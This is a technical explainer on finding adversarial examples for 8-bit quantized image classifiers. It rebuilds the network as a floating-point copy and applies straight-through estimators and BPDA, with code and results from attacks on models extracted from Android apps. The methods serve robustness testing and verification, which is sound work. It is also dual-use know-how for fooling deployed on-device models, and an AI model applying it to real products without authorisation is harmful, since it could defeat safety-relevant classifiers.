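# Gradient attacks on quantized neural networks through a float copy

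## Quantized networks and why they give no gradients

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by learned constants called weights, adds up the products and passes the results, called activations, to the next layer. Computers usually train networks with 32-bit floating-point numbers. A quantized network instead uses small integers, most often 8-bit, for both weights and activations. Engineers quantize networks to fit them into phones, cameras, cars and sensors. According to PyTorch, a widely used deep-learning library, 8-bit integers cut memory by a factor of four and typically make computation two to four times faster on hardware that supports them. Tesla built its Autopilot Hardware 3.0 to run 8-bit networks, as Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić noted in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* (2020). Most accelerator chips for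 very small devices run only 8-bit networks, according to Huckelberry, Garavagno and colleagues in *Breaking TinyML* (2026).

Like other neural networks, quantized networks can give a wrong answer after a small, deliberate change to an input. The most efficient ways to find such changes follow the network's gradient, the slope of its error with respect to each input value, but a quantized network has no usable gradient. An attacker or tester can instead rebuild the network in floating point with the same weights, search for changes using this float copy, and test them on the quantized network.

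### Real numbers and integer codes

Two constants link an integer code q to the real number r that it stands for. They are the scale s, a positive real number, and the zero point z, an integer:

q = Round(r/s + z)

r = s(q − z)

The scale s is the difference between the real values of neighbouring codes, and the zero point z is the code for r = 0. A result outside the available range, such as 0 to 255 for unsigned 8-bit codes, is clipped to the nearest end of that range. With s = 0.01 and z = 10, both 0.50 and 0.503 become code 60. The second formula turns 60 back into 0.50, so the difference of 0.003 is lost.

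Jacob, Kligys and colleagues at Google described this scheme in *Quantization and Training of Neural Networks for Efficient Integer-Arithmetic-Only Inference* (2017). Google used it in TensorFlow Lite, its software for running networks on phones. The scheme gives zero an exact code because networks often pad the edges of an image with zeros. Each array of weights or activations has its own scale and zero point. In static quantization, engineers fix these constants before deploying the network, usually by running sample inputs through it and recording the range of each activation. Google's *LiteRT 8-bit quantization specification* keeps the formula but uses signed codes, sets the zero point of all weights to 0 and lets each output channel of a convolution have its own weight scale.

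### One integer layer

In real arithmetic a typical layer computes a weighted sum of its inputs x, adds a constant (the bias b) and applies the ReLU function, which replaces negative results by zero. Writing each quantity as s(q − z) and solving for the output code gives, before rounding,

z_y + M · [ Σ (q_w − z_w)(q_x − z_x) + q_b ], where M = s_w · s_x / s_y

The subscripts w, x and y mark the weights, inputs and outputs, and the sum runs over the inputs. Everything in the square brackets is an integer. The device then works in this order:

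1. It multiplies the 8-bit codes, adds the products in a 32-bit accumulator and adds the bias, itself a 32-bit integer with scale s_w · s_x and zero point 0.
2. It rescales the sum by M and adds the output's zero point.
3. It rounds to the nearest integer.
4. It clips the result to the range of the output codes.
5. It applies ReLU, which here means raising any code below z_y to z_y.

The multiplier M is the only number that is not an integer. Jacob and colleagues found that it was always between 0 and 1 in practice, and they replace multiplication by M with a fixed-point integer multiplication followed by a bit shift, so the device needs no floating-point arithmetic.

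A neuron with inputs 0.50 and 0.30, weights 0.8 and −0.5, and bias 0.1 outputs 0.40 − 0.15 + 0.10 = 0.35 in real arithmetic. In the integer version, suppose the inputs have scale 0.01 and zero point 10, the weights have scale 0.02 and zero point 0, and the output has scale 0.04 and zero point 20. The input codes are then 60 and 40, and the weight codes are 40 and −25. The bias has scale 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.0002, so its code is 500. The sum is 40 × (60 − 10) − 25 × (40 − 10) + 500 = 1750. Multiplying by M = 0.0002/0.04 = 0.005 gives 8.75, and adding the output zero point gives 28.75, which rounds to 29. Clipping and ReLU do not change 29, which represents 0.04 × (29 − 20) = 0.36, an error of 0.01. If the first input were zero, the value before rounding would be 18.75. It would round to 19, and ReLU would raise it to 20, the code for zero.

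Implementations vary in the details. *Towards Efficient Verification of Quantized Neural Networks* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) puts the bias after the rescaling, whereas Jacob and colleagues and Google's specification put it before. The paper also merges clipping and ReLU into a single clip with a raised lower bound, as real systems do. Henzinger and colleagues use a simpler model that divides by a power of two and rounds down. PyTorch's *torch.round* sends ties to the even neighbour, so 2.5 becomes 2. Google accepts that some hardware will deviate slightly from its specification and produce results that differ in individual bits. A difference of one code rarely changes a network's overall accuracy, but it can decide the label of an input close to the border between two classes, where an attack tends to end up.

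### Adversarial examples and local robustness

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly, on purpose, so that the network gives it the wrong label. To make "slightly" precise, testers fix a radius, the largest change they allow to any single input value. Take a test image x with correct label l, and write F(x) for the network's answer. The network is locally robust at x if

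F(x′) = l for every x′ with max |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ radius

A network is not locally robust at x if it misclassifies even one x′ within the radius. Such an x′ is called a counterexample. A search that finds no counterexample does not prove that the network is robust at x, because the search may have missed one.

Checking every candidate is infeasible even for tiny images. Huang and colleagues tested networks on 784-pixel images of handwritten digits. At a radius of 4, the smallest they used, each pixel can take up to nine values, which allows up to 9⁷⁸⁴ images, or about 10⁷⁴⁸.

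A gradient attack needs far fewer trials. It computes how fast the loss, a measure of how wrong the network's answer is, rises with each input value. It then shifts all the values a little in the direction that raises the loss, and repeats both steps while staying within the radius. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard version. These slopes come from a backward pass, which works back from the loss through the network to the input, multiplying the slopes of the individual operations along the way. One pass yields the slopes for all 784 pixels.

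On a quantized network the backward pass fails for two separate reasons, and curing one leaves the other in place.

### Integer software has no backward pass

Developers write integer kernels, the routines that carry out a layer on a given chip, to run finished networks. This doesn't require gradients, so they leave out the backward pass. According to older PyTorch documentation, quantized operators support only the forward pass.

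That sentence is no longer in the documentation, because PyTorch is reorganizing its quantization tools. PyTorch's *Quantization* (2019), last updated in May 2026, directs users to a separate library, torchao, and announces the deletion of the old code. However, PyTorch's *Automatic differentiation package* (2016), updated in June 2026, still restricts gradients to floating-point and complex numbers, so an array of 8-bit integers anywhere between input and loss stops gradients from reaching the input. The current workflow still produces such arrays. Zhang (2026), in *PyTorch 2 Export Post Training Quantization*, gives code for one quantized layer in two forms. One uses integers throughout, while the default converts the integers to floating point, multiplies, and converts the result back. Both pass an 8-bit integer array to the next layer. Both are also only reference descriptions, which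 other tools later translate into the routines that run on the device.

Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2024) report in *Investigating White-Box Attacks for On-Device Models* that TensorFlow Lite also gives no access to gradients or to intermediate results. Google has since replaced it with LiteRT, which keeps the .tflite file format (Wang, Parikh and colleagues, *LiteRT*, 2026). LiteRT can train a network on a phone, which requires gradients, but only if the developer exported a training function with the network. Google's *On-Device Training with LiteRT* shows how to write one in TensorFlow. The function in its example works in 32-bit floating point, computes gradients for the weights and returns only the loss. A .tflite file usually has just one function, which runs the network and gives an attacker no gradients.

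This first obstacle is an engineering problem. Someone could write the missing backward pass or, as attackers and testers do in practice, rebuild the network in floating point.

### Rounding is flat between its jumps

A perfect backward pass would still be useless. The neuron above shows why. Hold its second input at code 40 and move the first one code at a time:

| First input code | Value before rounding | Output code |
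|---|---|---|
| 58 | 28.35 | 28 |
| 59 | 28.55 | 29 |
| 60 | 28.75 | 29 |
| 61 | 28.95 | 29 |
| 62 | 29.15 | 29 |
| 63 | 29.35 | 29 |
| 64 | 29.55 | 30 |

Before rounding, the value rises by 0.2 for each input code, which is M times the weight code (0.005 × 40). After rounding, the output stays the same for five codes and then jumps, so its graph is a staircase. The slope is zero on every step and, as Huckelberry and colleagues point out, does not exist at the jumps. In the forum thread *Torch.round() gradient*, a user computes the slope of PyTorch's rounding function at 1.5 and gets 0.

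By the chain rule, the slope of the output code with respect to the input code is the slope of the rounding times 0.2, which is 0 × 0.2 = 0. Clipping and ReLU also have flat parts, but within their working range they have slope 1 and let the gradient through, whereas rounding blocks it everywhere. A quantized network rounds after each layer, so every path from the loss back to the input contains at least one factor of zero, and the gradient is zero for every pixel of every image.

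An attack that follows such a gradient never leaves its starting point, and a tester who does not know why may mistake the failure for robustness. The average increase of 0.2 per code still provides the information the attack needs. The usual remedy is to replace the true slope of the rounding with a made-up one.

### Networks that round only their weights

Many language models use weight-only quantization, a milder form that leaves the gradient intact. The file stores the weights in a low-bit format, the software converts them back to floating point before multiplying, and the activations stay in floating point. NVIDIA's *TorchAO Backend (Weight-Only PTQ)*, for instance, offers 8-bit weights and ignores any setting for activations. The main benefit is reduced storage, as Jacob and colleagues noted of early methods of this kind.

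In a weight-only version of the neuron, the weight codes 40 and −25 turn back into 0.8 and −0.5, the inputs remain 0.50 and 0.30, and the output is 0.35. Its slope with respect to the first input is 0.8, the weight itself. Rounding did take place, but once, when the engineers made the file. It changed the constants of the network slightly and put no staircase between input and output. The software may still lack a backward pass for its fast routines, but unpacking the weights into an ordinary floating-point network cures that completely, with no need for a made-up slope. (In a language model the gradient leads back to the vectors that represent the words. Choosing actual words to match is a different problem, and full-precision models have it too.)

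The second obstacle chiefly concerns networks that also round their activations. These are common on small devices, and PyTorch's *PT2E Quantization* describes its export workflow as aimed at hardware that requires both weights and activations to be integers. Finding 8-bit weights in a file is not enough to tell whether the network rounds its activations. In dynamic-range quantization, according to Qualcomm's *Export a TensorFlow model to LiteRT*, only the weights are stored as integers, but the device rounds the activations to 8 bits as it runs. The activations therefore change in steps again, and the size of each step now depends on the input.

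### Who needs the search

The method most obviously suits attackers who have the model file, which is easy to get. Zhou and colleagues went through 173,905 Android apps from Google Play, found 674 that contained TensorFlow components and extracted 244 models from them with a standard unpacking tool. The file format is public, so anyone with the file can read the weights, scales and zero points. *ModelObfuscator* (2023) proposes a way to hide this information. Huckelberry and colleagues describe an attacker without the file, who can only feed images into a device, see which label comes out and train a substitute model on the answers. Their examples are fairly mundane, such as a sticker on a licence plate that hides a car from a parking monitor, but many of these devices are hard or impossible to update once someone has found a pattern that works.

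Developers and outside testers need the search to find out how robust a product is before others do. A developer normally still has the original float model and could attack it with ordinary tools, but the result would be about a different network, so a test of the shipped network has to use the shipped integers. Henzinger and colleagues cite earlier work in which a small network met or violated the same specification depending only on the precision of the arithmetic, and networks from practice showed the same discrepancy.

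The third group of users writes verification tools, which try either to prove that a network is locally robust or to find a counterexample. Huang and colleagues built a gradient search into theirs because, if the search finds a counterexample, the tool can skip the exact solver, which may otherwise spend many minutes on a single image.

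## Building a float copy with the same weights

To build a float copy, a tester reads the constants from the model file and writes each layer in floating-point operations, with rounding and clipping where the integer network has them. The tester then compares the outputs of the two networks.

### Reading the model file

For each layer, the tester needs the weight codes, the bias, and the scales and zero points of the input, weights and output. A .tflite file contains all of them. Google's specification sets rules for some of the scales and zero points. Each bias must have the scale and zero point described earlier. The output of a softmax, the function that turns final scores into probabilities, must have scale 1/256 and zero point −128. Max pooling and concatenation must have the same scale and zero point at input and output. If the extracted numbers break one of these rules, the tester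 has probably misread the file.

PyTorch stores the bias as a 32-bit floating-point number, but how the bias is used depends on the library that supplies the integer kernels. According to a reply in the forum thread *Bias in MobileNet V2 int8 model*, FBGEMM adds the bias unquantized after the integer multiplication, while QNNPACK first converts it to a 32-bit integer. The same file therefore produces a slightly different network with each library, so the tester has to know which one the product uses.

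ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange) is an open format for moving networks between frameworks. ONNX Runtime is a program that runs ONNX files, and its guide *Quantize ONNX Models* describes two ways to store a quantized network. The first defines each quantized layer as a single operation, which the tester must rebuild for the float copy. The second, QDQ, is already most of a float copy, since it keeps the ordinary layers and inserts a pair of operations between them, one to quantize the values and one to convert them back to real numbers.

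### Rebuilding a layer

There are two ways to write the layer in floating point. In the first, usually called fake quantization, the tester converts the weight codes to real numbers with s(q − z), multiplies them by real-valued inputs, and rounds the result to the nearest value that has a code. *A White Paper on Neural Network Quantization* (2021) puts one such rounding step before the multiplication, for the weights, and another after the activation function. A float copy needs only the second, because its weights come from codes and are already rounded.

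The second way keeps the integer codes but stores them as floating-point numbers. The copy then goes through the same steps as the integer layer, from the sum of products to clipping and ReLU. *QFT* (2022), a method for tuning quantized networks, models the rescaling explicitly this way, so the only remaining difference is that 32-bit floats represent the integers.

Both ways give the same result in exact arithmetic. For the neuron with inputs 0.50 and 0.30, the first computes 0.35 and divides it by the output scale of 0.04 to get 8.75. The second multiplies the sum 1750 by 0.005 and also gets 8.75. The first way is less exact on a computer, because most scales can't be represented exactly in binary and every multiplication by a scale introduces a small error.

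Many image networks also contain batch normalization, a step that shifts and rescales each channel using statistics collected during training. Once training is over, these statistics are constants, and engineers merge them into the preceding layer before quantizing it:

w_merged = γw / √(σ² + ε)

b_merged = β + γ(b − μ) / √(σ² + ε)

Here μ and σ² are the stored mean and variance, γ and β are learned constants, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. The weight codes in the file already include the normalization. A tester who rebuilds the network from its training code therefore needs to delete the batch normalization layers, or the copy will apply the normalization twice. *HAWQV3* (2020), a method for integer-only networks, criticises the related practice of simulating a quantized network with batch normalization left in floating point, because integer-only hardware cannot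 run the simulated network.

### Where to put the rounding

Jacob and colleagues round activations in the simulation at the same points as the device. If a device fuses a convolution, its bias and its ReLU into one operation, it rounds the result to 8 bits only at the end, so the copy must do the same.

The rule is easy to break at skip connections, which add the output of an earlier layer to that of a later one. The two outputs usually have different scales, so the integer network rescales one to match the other, which involves rounding, then adds them and rescales the sum. Ordinary fake quantization adds the real numbers and rounds only the sum. *HAWQV3* gives an example with an output scale of 1 and the values 4.4 and 2.4. Fake quantization adds them to get 6.8 and rounds to 7, whereas an integer network that rounds each value first gets 4 + 2 = 6.

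Such errors can build up. *HAWQV3* ran ResNet50, an image classifier with many skip connections, once with ordinary fake quantization in PyTorch and once in integer arithmetic. With 4-bit integers, the relative difference between the activations was small in the first layers but exceeded 95% in the last ones. An error of one code is far worse at 4 bits, where there are 16 codes, than at 8 bits, where there are 256. *HAWQV3* also compared its own integer-only networks with their PyTorch versions, layer by layer, and these matched to machine precision, so floating point did not cause the drift. A copy that rounds in the right places can follow the integer network closely even through many layers.

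### Keeping the rounding or dropping it

Huang and colleagues keep every rounding step in the copy but rewrite each one so that it has a usable slope. They considered deleting the rounding, which would make the copy an ordinary differentiable network, but objected that a layer's slope can depend on its inputs. Without rounding, each layer receives slightly wrong values, computes its slope at the wrong point, and passes on an error that grows from layer to layer.

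This effect is limited for layers that consist of a weighted sum and ReLU. The slope of the weighted sum is given by the weights, whatever the input, and ReLU has slope 0 or 1. A small error in the input changes the slope only if it switches a neuron on or off, or moves its value into or out of the clipped range. The error also changes the final scores, and therefore the loss.

Zhou and colleagues took the simpler route in REOM, their tool for converting phone models to PyTorch. PyTorch could not differentiate the ONNX operation that quantizes activations, so REOM replaces it with basic operations:

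y = Clip(Add(Div(x, scale), zero point))

This formula has no rounding, whereas the operation it replaces, ONNX's *QuantizeLinear*, rounds x/scale to the nearest integer, with ties going to the even neighbour. In the example neuron, REOM's formula outputs 28.75 where the integer network outputs 29. The copy's output rises smoothly by 0.2 per input code, so PyTorch can compute a useful gradient without a made-up slope.

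Leaving out the rounding makes the copy less faithful to the quantized network. Each omitted rounding changes a value by up to half a quantization step, and the next layer combines many of these changes. The quantized network may therefore correctly label an image that the copy misclassifies, or misclassify one that the copy labels correctly. If the copy keeps the rounding, its outputs can match the integer network's almost perfectly, but its gradient is an approximation.

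### REOM and the models from Android apps

Zhou and colleagues first tried existing tools on the 244 models they had extracted from Android apps. One tool converted each .tflite file to ONNX, and another converted the ONNX file to PyTorch. Both conversions succeeded for only 16 models (6.6%), none of which contained the operations that cause trouble. The most common problem, found in 156 of the other models, was a structure that PyTorch could not accept, such as an extra branch that converts 8-bit weights to real numbers while the network runs. REOM does this conversion in advance and stores the resulting weights. In 100 models, operations such as the quantizing step had no differentiable counterpart, and REOM rebuilt them from basic operations. Some models had more than one problem.

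Another 24 models used custom or outdated operations. For these, REOM looks for a supported operation with a similar name, runs both on 100 random inputs and accepts the replacement if the outputs differ by at most 0.1. This worked for 6 of the 24. A limit of 0.01 would have allowed replacements for only 2 models, and a limit of 100 for all 24, including replacements that do something else. In total, REOM converted 226 of the 244 models, or 92.6%.

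Zhou and colleagues measured how closely the copies matched by feeding 100 random inputs to each pair and dividing the average output difference by the output range. Most differences were below 0.001, and some were between 0.001 and 0.08. Models with quantizing and dequantizing operations typically differed by 0.001 to 0.01. Image resizing caused differences of up to 0.05 because PyTorch lacks some of TensorFlow Lite's interpolation methods.

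The copy's missing rounding is a more likely cause of the quantization differences than its use of 32-bit floats, which is the paper's explanation. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026), a study of quantized language models, compared fake quantization with true integer multiplication in nine layers of GPT-2 Small. With 8-bit weights and activations, 32-bit floats caused a relative error of about 0.0000002. That figure is for single layers, and errors can grow through a network, but it is several thousand times smaller than the differences in REOM's quantized models.

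Zhou and colleagues then used PGD and a close variant to attack nine image classifiers, taken from an earlier study of phone apps and from the model library TensorFlow Hub. They ran 400 steps on the copy for each image and tested the result on the phone model, counting only images that the phone model had classified correctly before the attack. For comparison, they also generated attack images on a substitute model, a similar public network that they had fine-tuned for the same task. The table gives their results, in percent, for PGD attacks that aim for any wrong label. The column headings give the maximum change allowed to each image.

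| Task | Accuracy, phone model | Accuracy, copy | Success from copy, 0.01 | Success from copy, 0.1 | Success from copy, 1.0 | Success from substitute, 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit | 100.00 | 100.00 | 2.90 | 28.12 | 99.55 | 4.02 |
| Skin cancer | 80.60 | 80.51 | 1.91 | 20.58 | 100.00 | 3.02 |
| Objects (ImageNet) | 70.62 | 70.59 | 89.03 | 96.14 | 99.65 | 10.23 |
| Sign language | 98.24 | 98.71 | 0.60 | 31.05 | 100.00 | 12.42 |
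| Plants | 95.08 | 95.00 | 72.31 | 80.40 | 99.92 | 41.40 |
| Cassava disease | 93.12 | 91.76 | 57.97 | 67.11 | 99.87 | 30.86 |
| Plant disease | 93.20 | 93.20 | 0.80 | 14.79 | 100.00 | 1.96 |
| Insects | 96.48 | 96.48 | 41.82 | 53.77 | 96.27 | 23.89 |
| Birds | 92.50 | 92.07 | 56.00 | 67.99 | 99.49 | 27.72 |

According to the paper's summary, REOM raises the success rate from 10.23% to 89.03% with changes a hundred times smaller (0.01 instead of 1.0). Both rates come from the ImageNet model, where the copy did best at the smallest size, 0.01. On four of the nine models, its success rate at that size was below 3%. Comparing the two methods at the same size is more informative. At 1.0, the copy succeeded on at least 96% of images for every model, while the substitute never exceeded 42%.

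Attacks that aimed for one particular wrong label were harder. At size 1.0, PGD using the copy succeeded on 72% to 99.9% of images, depending on the model, compared with at most 11% using the substitute. At size 0.01, PGD using the copy succeeded on less than 4% of images for every model except the cassava classifier, where it succeeded on 19%.

The sizes are ℓ2 distances (the square root of the sum of squared changes), so they can't be compared with a radius, which limits each pixel separately. They are also surprisingly small. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, one step of an 8-bit pixel is 1/255, and a distance of 0.01 allows at most six pixel values to change by one step. Either the attack used changes finer than 8-bit images can hold, or the paper measured distance on another scale. A phone camera may therefore be unable to produce an image with a change of the smallest size.

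The results strongly support using the model's own weights instead of a substitute. They do not show whether dropping the rounding weakens the attack, because Zhou and colleagues did not test a copy that kept it. They also did not report results separately for quantized and unquantized models. The accuracy figures are weak evidence on this question too, because two networks can have the same accuracy but misclassify different images.

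### Why the copy may not match exactly

A copy that rounds in all the right places can still differ from the integer network in individual codes. Ties are the simplest case. If the example neuron receives 0.30 and 0, its sum is 40 × 30 + 500 = 1700, and multiplying by 0.005 gives exactly 8.5. Jacob and colleagues round ties away from zero, so the device rounds 8.5 to 9 and outputs 9 + 20 = 29. In the copy, PyTorch rounds 8.5 to the even neighbour, 8, and the output is 28. With an odd zero point, the copy's output also depends on whether the zero point is added before or after rounding. For a zero point of 21, rounding first gives 8 + 21 = 29, while adding first gives 29.5, which PyTorch rounds to 30.

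Hardware may use yet another rounding rule. Jacob and colleagues found that a shift instruction on Arm processors rounds ties upward, so that −12/2³ = −1.5 becomes −1 instead of −2. This small bias noticeably reduced the accuracy of whole networks, and they added steps to correct it. Ties are rare when the scales are arbitrary numbers such as 0.1069, but much more common when every scale is a power of two. If M is 1/256, for example, one sum in 256 is a tie.

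Fixed-point rescaling adds a second rounding. Jacob and colleagues write the multiplier M as M₀ · 2⁻ⁿ, with M₀ between 0.5 and 1, and store M₀ as a 32-bit integer. For M = 0.005, M₀ is 0.64 and n is 7. The device multiplies the sum by M₀ and rounds, then divides the result by 2ⁿ with an n-bit shift and rounds again. If the first product is 1087.6, the device rounds it to 1088, divides by 128 to get 8.5, and rounds up to 9. A copy that rounds only once computes 1087.6/128 = 8.497 and gets 8. The tester can remove this difference by making the copy round at both steps.

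Overflow can cause much larger errors. Intel's *Nuances of int8 Computations* describes an instruction that multiplies unsigned by signed 8-bit numbers and adds the products in pairs. It caps each sum at 32,767, the largest signed 16-bit number. The correct answer for 255 × 127 + 255 × 127 is 64,770, so the result is 32,003 too low. With M = 0.005, that would move the output by 160 codes. The problem affects Intel processors that have the AVX2 or AVX-512 instructions but lack the later DL Boost extension, which computes the sum exactly. The same file can therefore give different answers on two computers, and a counterexample found on one may fail on the other. As a remedy, ONNX Runtime has an option to limit weights to 7 bits. Jacob and colleagues avoid the problem on Arm processors by never using the weight code −128, which guarantees that the sum of two signed products fits into 16 bits.

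The float copy can make errors in large sums, because a 32-bit float can represent every whole number only up to 2²⁴, or 16,777,216. The product of an unsigned and a signed 8-bit number has a magnitude of at most 255 × 128 = 32,640, so a sum of up to 514 such products always stays within this limit. A layer with 784 inputs, one for each pixel of a small digit image, could reach 25.6 million. Real sums rarely come close, because positive and negative products largely cancel. The effect of an error is also usually small. An error of 1 in the sum moves the example neuron by 0.005 codes before rounding. A tester who wants certainty can use 64-bit floats, which represent every whole number up to 2⁵³.

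The GPT-2 measurements in *Bits Under ZK-LLM* suggest how much the number format matters for copies that convert codes to real numbers before multiplying. With scales that were powers of two, 32-bit floats reproduced the integer results exactly at 8 and 12 bits. With ordinary scales, the relative error at 8 bits was about 2 × 10⁻⁷. For a value near 100 codes, this is an error of 0.00002 codes, so very roughly one activation in 50,000 would round to a different code. BF16, a 16-bit format popular for language models, had a relative error of about 2 × 10⁻³, or 0.2 codes at the same value, which is too coarse for a float copy. Quantizing these layers to 8 bits had changed their outputs by 68%, so a float copy can be much closer to the quantized network than the original float model is.

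### Testing for agreement

The tester can find most of these problems by comparing integer codes layer by layer:

1. Record the software version, kernel library and processor of the product, and run the quantized network on the same combination throughout.
2. Give both networks identical input codes. Otherwise, a difference in how they scale or crop images will look like an error in the copy.
3. Test each layer separately. Feed it the codes that the integer network produced in the layer before, and compare the output codes. A wrong zero point or bias scale causes large errors on almost every input, while a different rule for ties causes occasional errors of one code.
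4. Run both networks from start to finish and count the differing codes in each layer and the differing labels. If every layer passed on its own but the differences grow quickly with depth, check how the copy handles skip connections and other joins between layers.
5. Repeat the comparison with 64-bit floats. Differences that disappear came from the precision of the copy, and those that remain come from rounding rules, rescaling or overflow.
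6. If the product may run on older Intel processors, compare the quantized network on an affected and an unaffected one.

ONNX Runtime has functions that make a network output all its activations and match them with another network's. Its developers wrote them to compare a quantized network with the original float model, but they also work for steps 3 and 4. If the software on the device outputs only the final scores, the tester has to compare those.

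For step 6, OpenVINO's *[Deprecated] Saturation (overflow) Issue Workaround*, a guide for Intel's software for running networks, gives an accuracy difference of more than 1% as the main sign of overflow. This threshold is too coarse for attacks, since an overflow can change the labels of a few borderline images while barely changing overall accuracy.

The choice of test images matters for the same reason. Most ordinary images lie far from the border between two classes, so even a poor copy will label them correctly. Images that a trial attack has already pushed towards the border are a stricter test. If only the copy misclassifies one of these images, running it on the quantized network will expose the mistake. But if only the quantized network misclassifies it, a search that relies on the copy's labels will discard a real counterexample.

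## Putting a slope where the rounding is

A float copy that keeps every rounding step needs a surrogate gradient. The copy rounds as usual in the forward pass but uses a made-up slope for each rounding step in the backward pass. The most common slope is 1, because over a wide enough range a rounded value rises as fast as the unrounded value.

### The straight-through estimator

The surrogate gradient with slope 1 is called the straight-through estimator because the backward pass sends the gradient straight through the rounding step unchanged. Bengio, Léonard and Courville (2013) named it in *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation* and credited the idea to a 2012 lecture by Geoffrey Hinton, who treated neurons that output only 0 or 1 as if they passed on their input. Yin, Lyu and colleagues (2019) trace it back further in *Understanding Straight-Through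 Estimator in Training Activation Quantized Neural Nets*, to the learning rule of the perceptron, a single-layer network from the 1950s.

Bengio and colleagues tested the estimator on handwritten digits, in a network where 2,000 random on/off neurons decided which parts of another layer to use. It gave a test error of 1.39%, compared with 1.87% to 1.96% for three more elaborate methods. They warned that the estimator is biased, meaning its average differs from the true gradient. It has the right sign for a single layer of on/off neurons, but this isn't guaranteed with more layers.

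These researchers wanted to train networks, so they needed gradients with respect to the weights. An attack keeps the weights fixed and changes the input, but its backward pass goes through the same rounding steps, so it can use the same trick.

### The estimator in code

Huang and colleagues replace each rounding step in their copy with

y = Round(x) + x − detach(x)

In PyTorch, rounding can be written as Round(x) + x − detach(x), where detach(x) has the same value as x but the backward pass treats it as a constant. In the forward pass, the last two terms cancel and leave Round(x). In the backward pass, the three terms have slopes 0, 1 and 0, so the total slope is 1.

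The order of the terms matters slightly on a computer. For x = 28.35 in 32-bit floats, adding x to 28 and then subtracting it again gives 27.999998, because the intermediate sum needs more digits than the format has. Writing the formula as x + detach(Round(x) − x) avoids this error and gives exactly 28. The following code applies this version to the example neuron with inputs 0.50 and 0.30:

```python
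import torch

def round_ste(x):
    return x + (torch.round(x) - x).detach()

q = torch.tensor([60., 40.], requires_grad=True)  # input codes
w = torch.tensor([40., -25.])                     # weight codes

total = (w * (q - 10)).sum() + 500                # 1750
y = round_ste(0.005 * total + 20)                 # 28.75 becomes 29
y = torch.clamp(y, 20, 255)                       # clipping and ReLU
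y.backward()
print(y.item(), q.grad)                           # 29.0 and [0.2, -0.125]
```

The output is 29, as on the device. The gradient for the first input is 0.2, which is the average rise in output per input code in this neuron's earlier table. With `torch.round` alone, the gradients for both inputs would be 0. If the copy reproduces a device that rounds twice when rescaling, both rounding steps need `round_ste`.

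### Backward pass differentiable approximation

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) brought the trick to attacks and generalized it. They examined nine defences against adversarial examples from ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference, and found that seven worked by making gradients useless to an attacker. Some of these defences put a step g with no usable slope in front of an ordinary classifier f, so the network computes f(g(x)) for an image x. If g(x) is close to x, the attacker can treat the slope of g as 1. The attacker then runs g normally in the forward pass and uses the gradient of f at g(x).

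When a step does not resemble the identity, the attacker uses the slope of some other differentiable function that approximates the step. Athalye and colleagues call the general method backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The straight-through estimator is the special case in which the approximating function is y = x.

BPDA used the identity function in place of rounding when it computed gradients for bit-depth reduction, a defence that rounds pixel values to fewer levels. Thermometer encoding needed a different function, because it replaces each pixel with a row of ones and zeros that records which thresholds the pixel exceeds. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Each entry can be computed by clipping a linear function of the pixel value to the range from 0 to 1 and then rounding down, and BPDA used the slope of the clipped function before rounding. The network had appeared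 robust only because the defence's designers tested it with a weaker attack of their own, which left it with 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, when each pixel could change by up to 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1. BPDA reduced the accuracy to 0% with the same limit, and to 1% with about half that limit.

BPDA often needs more steps than an attack with true gradients, because each step goes in a slightly wrong direction. It also depends on using the approximating function only in the backward pass. When Athalye and colleagues used it in both passes, the attack on the thermometer encoding defence became many times less effective, and the attack on a defence that cleans up images with a generative model failed completely.

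### Why deleting the rounding gives a different gradient

Deleting a rounding step from the copy amounts to replacing it with y = x in both passes. For a single step this seems harmless, because the slope is 1 either way. The difference appears in the next layer. Suppose the first layer computes a = f₁(x), the network rounds a, and the second layer applies f₂. The two gradients are

with the straight-through estimator: f₂′(Round(a)) · f₁′(x)

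with the rounding deleted: f₂′(a) · f₁′(x)

They differ only in the point at which the copy takes the slope of the second layer, but that can decide whether there is a gradient at all. Take x = 4, a first layer that computes 0.4x, and a second layer that computes ReLU(5h − 9), where h is the output of the first:

| | Rounding kept | Rounding deleted |
|---|---|---|
| First layer, 0.4 · 4 | 1.6, rounded to 2 | 1.6 |
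| Second layer before ReLU | 5 · 2 − 9 = 1 | 5 · 1.6 − 9 = −1 |
| Output | 1 | 0 |
| Gradient | 5 · 0.4 = 2 | 0 |

In the network with rounding, the output jumps from 0 to 1 at x = 3.75 and from 1 to 6 at x = 6.25. The second jump is 5 high and the steps are 2.5 wide, which gives a slope of 2, matching the surrogate gradient. Starting from x = 4, an attack can lower the output by reducing x by a little more than 0.25. In the copy without rounding, the second unit is inactive and the gradient is 0, so an attack that uses this copy stays at x = 4.

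Deleting the rounding changes the final scores as well as switching units on or off. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the scores influence how strongly the gradient favours each wrong class, so the copy may steer the attack towards a different label.

Both effects are usually small at 8 bits and grow as the number of bits falls. The failures that Athalye and colleagues saw when they replaced a step in both passes came from much larger changes than 8-bit rounding, such as thermometer encoding, which turns every value into 0 or 1. So their result does not contradict the high success rates of REOM, the tool that drops rounding from its copies of phone models. Still, keeping the rounding takes one line of code and avoids the problem.

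### Clipping and saturated units

Clipping needs no made-up slope, and PyTorch differentiates it automatically. A saturated unit, one whose value lies outside the range of codes, has slope 0 and blocks the gradient. This happens in the example neuron when its first input is zero, because small changes to the inputs then don't change the output.

A rounding step of slope 1 followed by clipping has the same overall slope as clipping alone. *Custom Gradient Estimators are Straight-Through Estimators in Disguise* (Schoenbauer, Moro and colleagues, 2024) defines this clip-shaped surrogate as the quantizer with its rounding removed. Some authors instead give the whole activation function a slope of 1 everywhere, even where ReLU and clipping make it flat. Yin and colleagues compared these two slopes and that of an unclipped ReLU by training image classifiers with low-bit activations and floating-point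 weights. The table gives the validation accuracy in percent.

| Network and data | Bits | Slope 1 everywhere | Slope of ReLU | Slope of clipped ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5, digits | 2 | 98.49 | 99.24 | 99.23 |
| LeNet-5, digits | 4 | 98.98 | 99.32 | 99.24 |
| VGG-11, CIFAR-10 | 2 | 86.58 | 88.69 | 90.92 |
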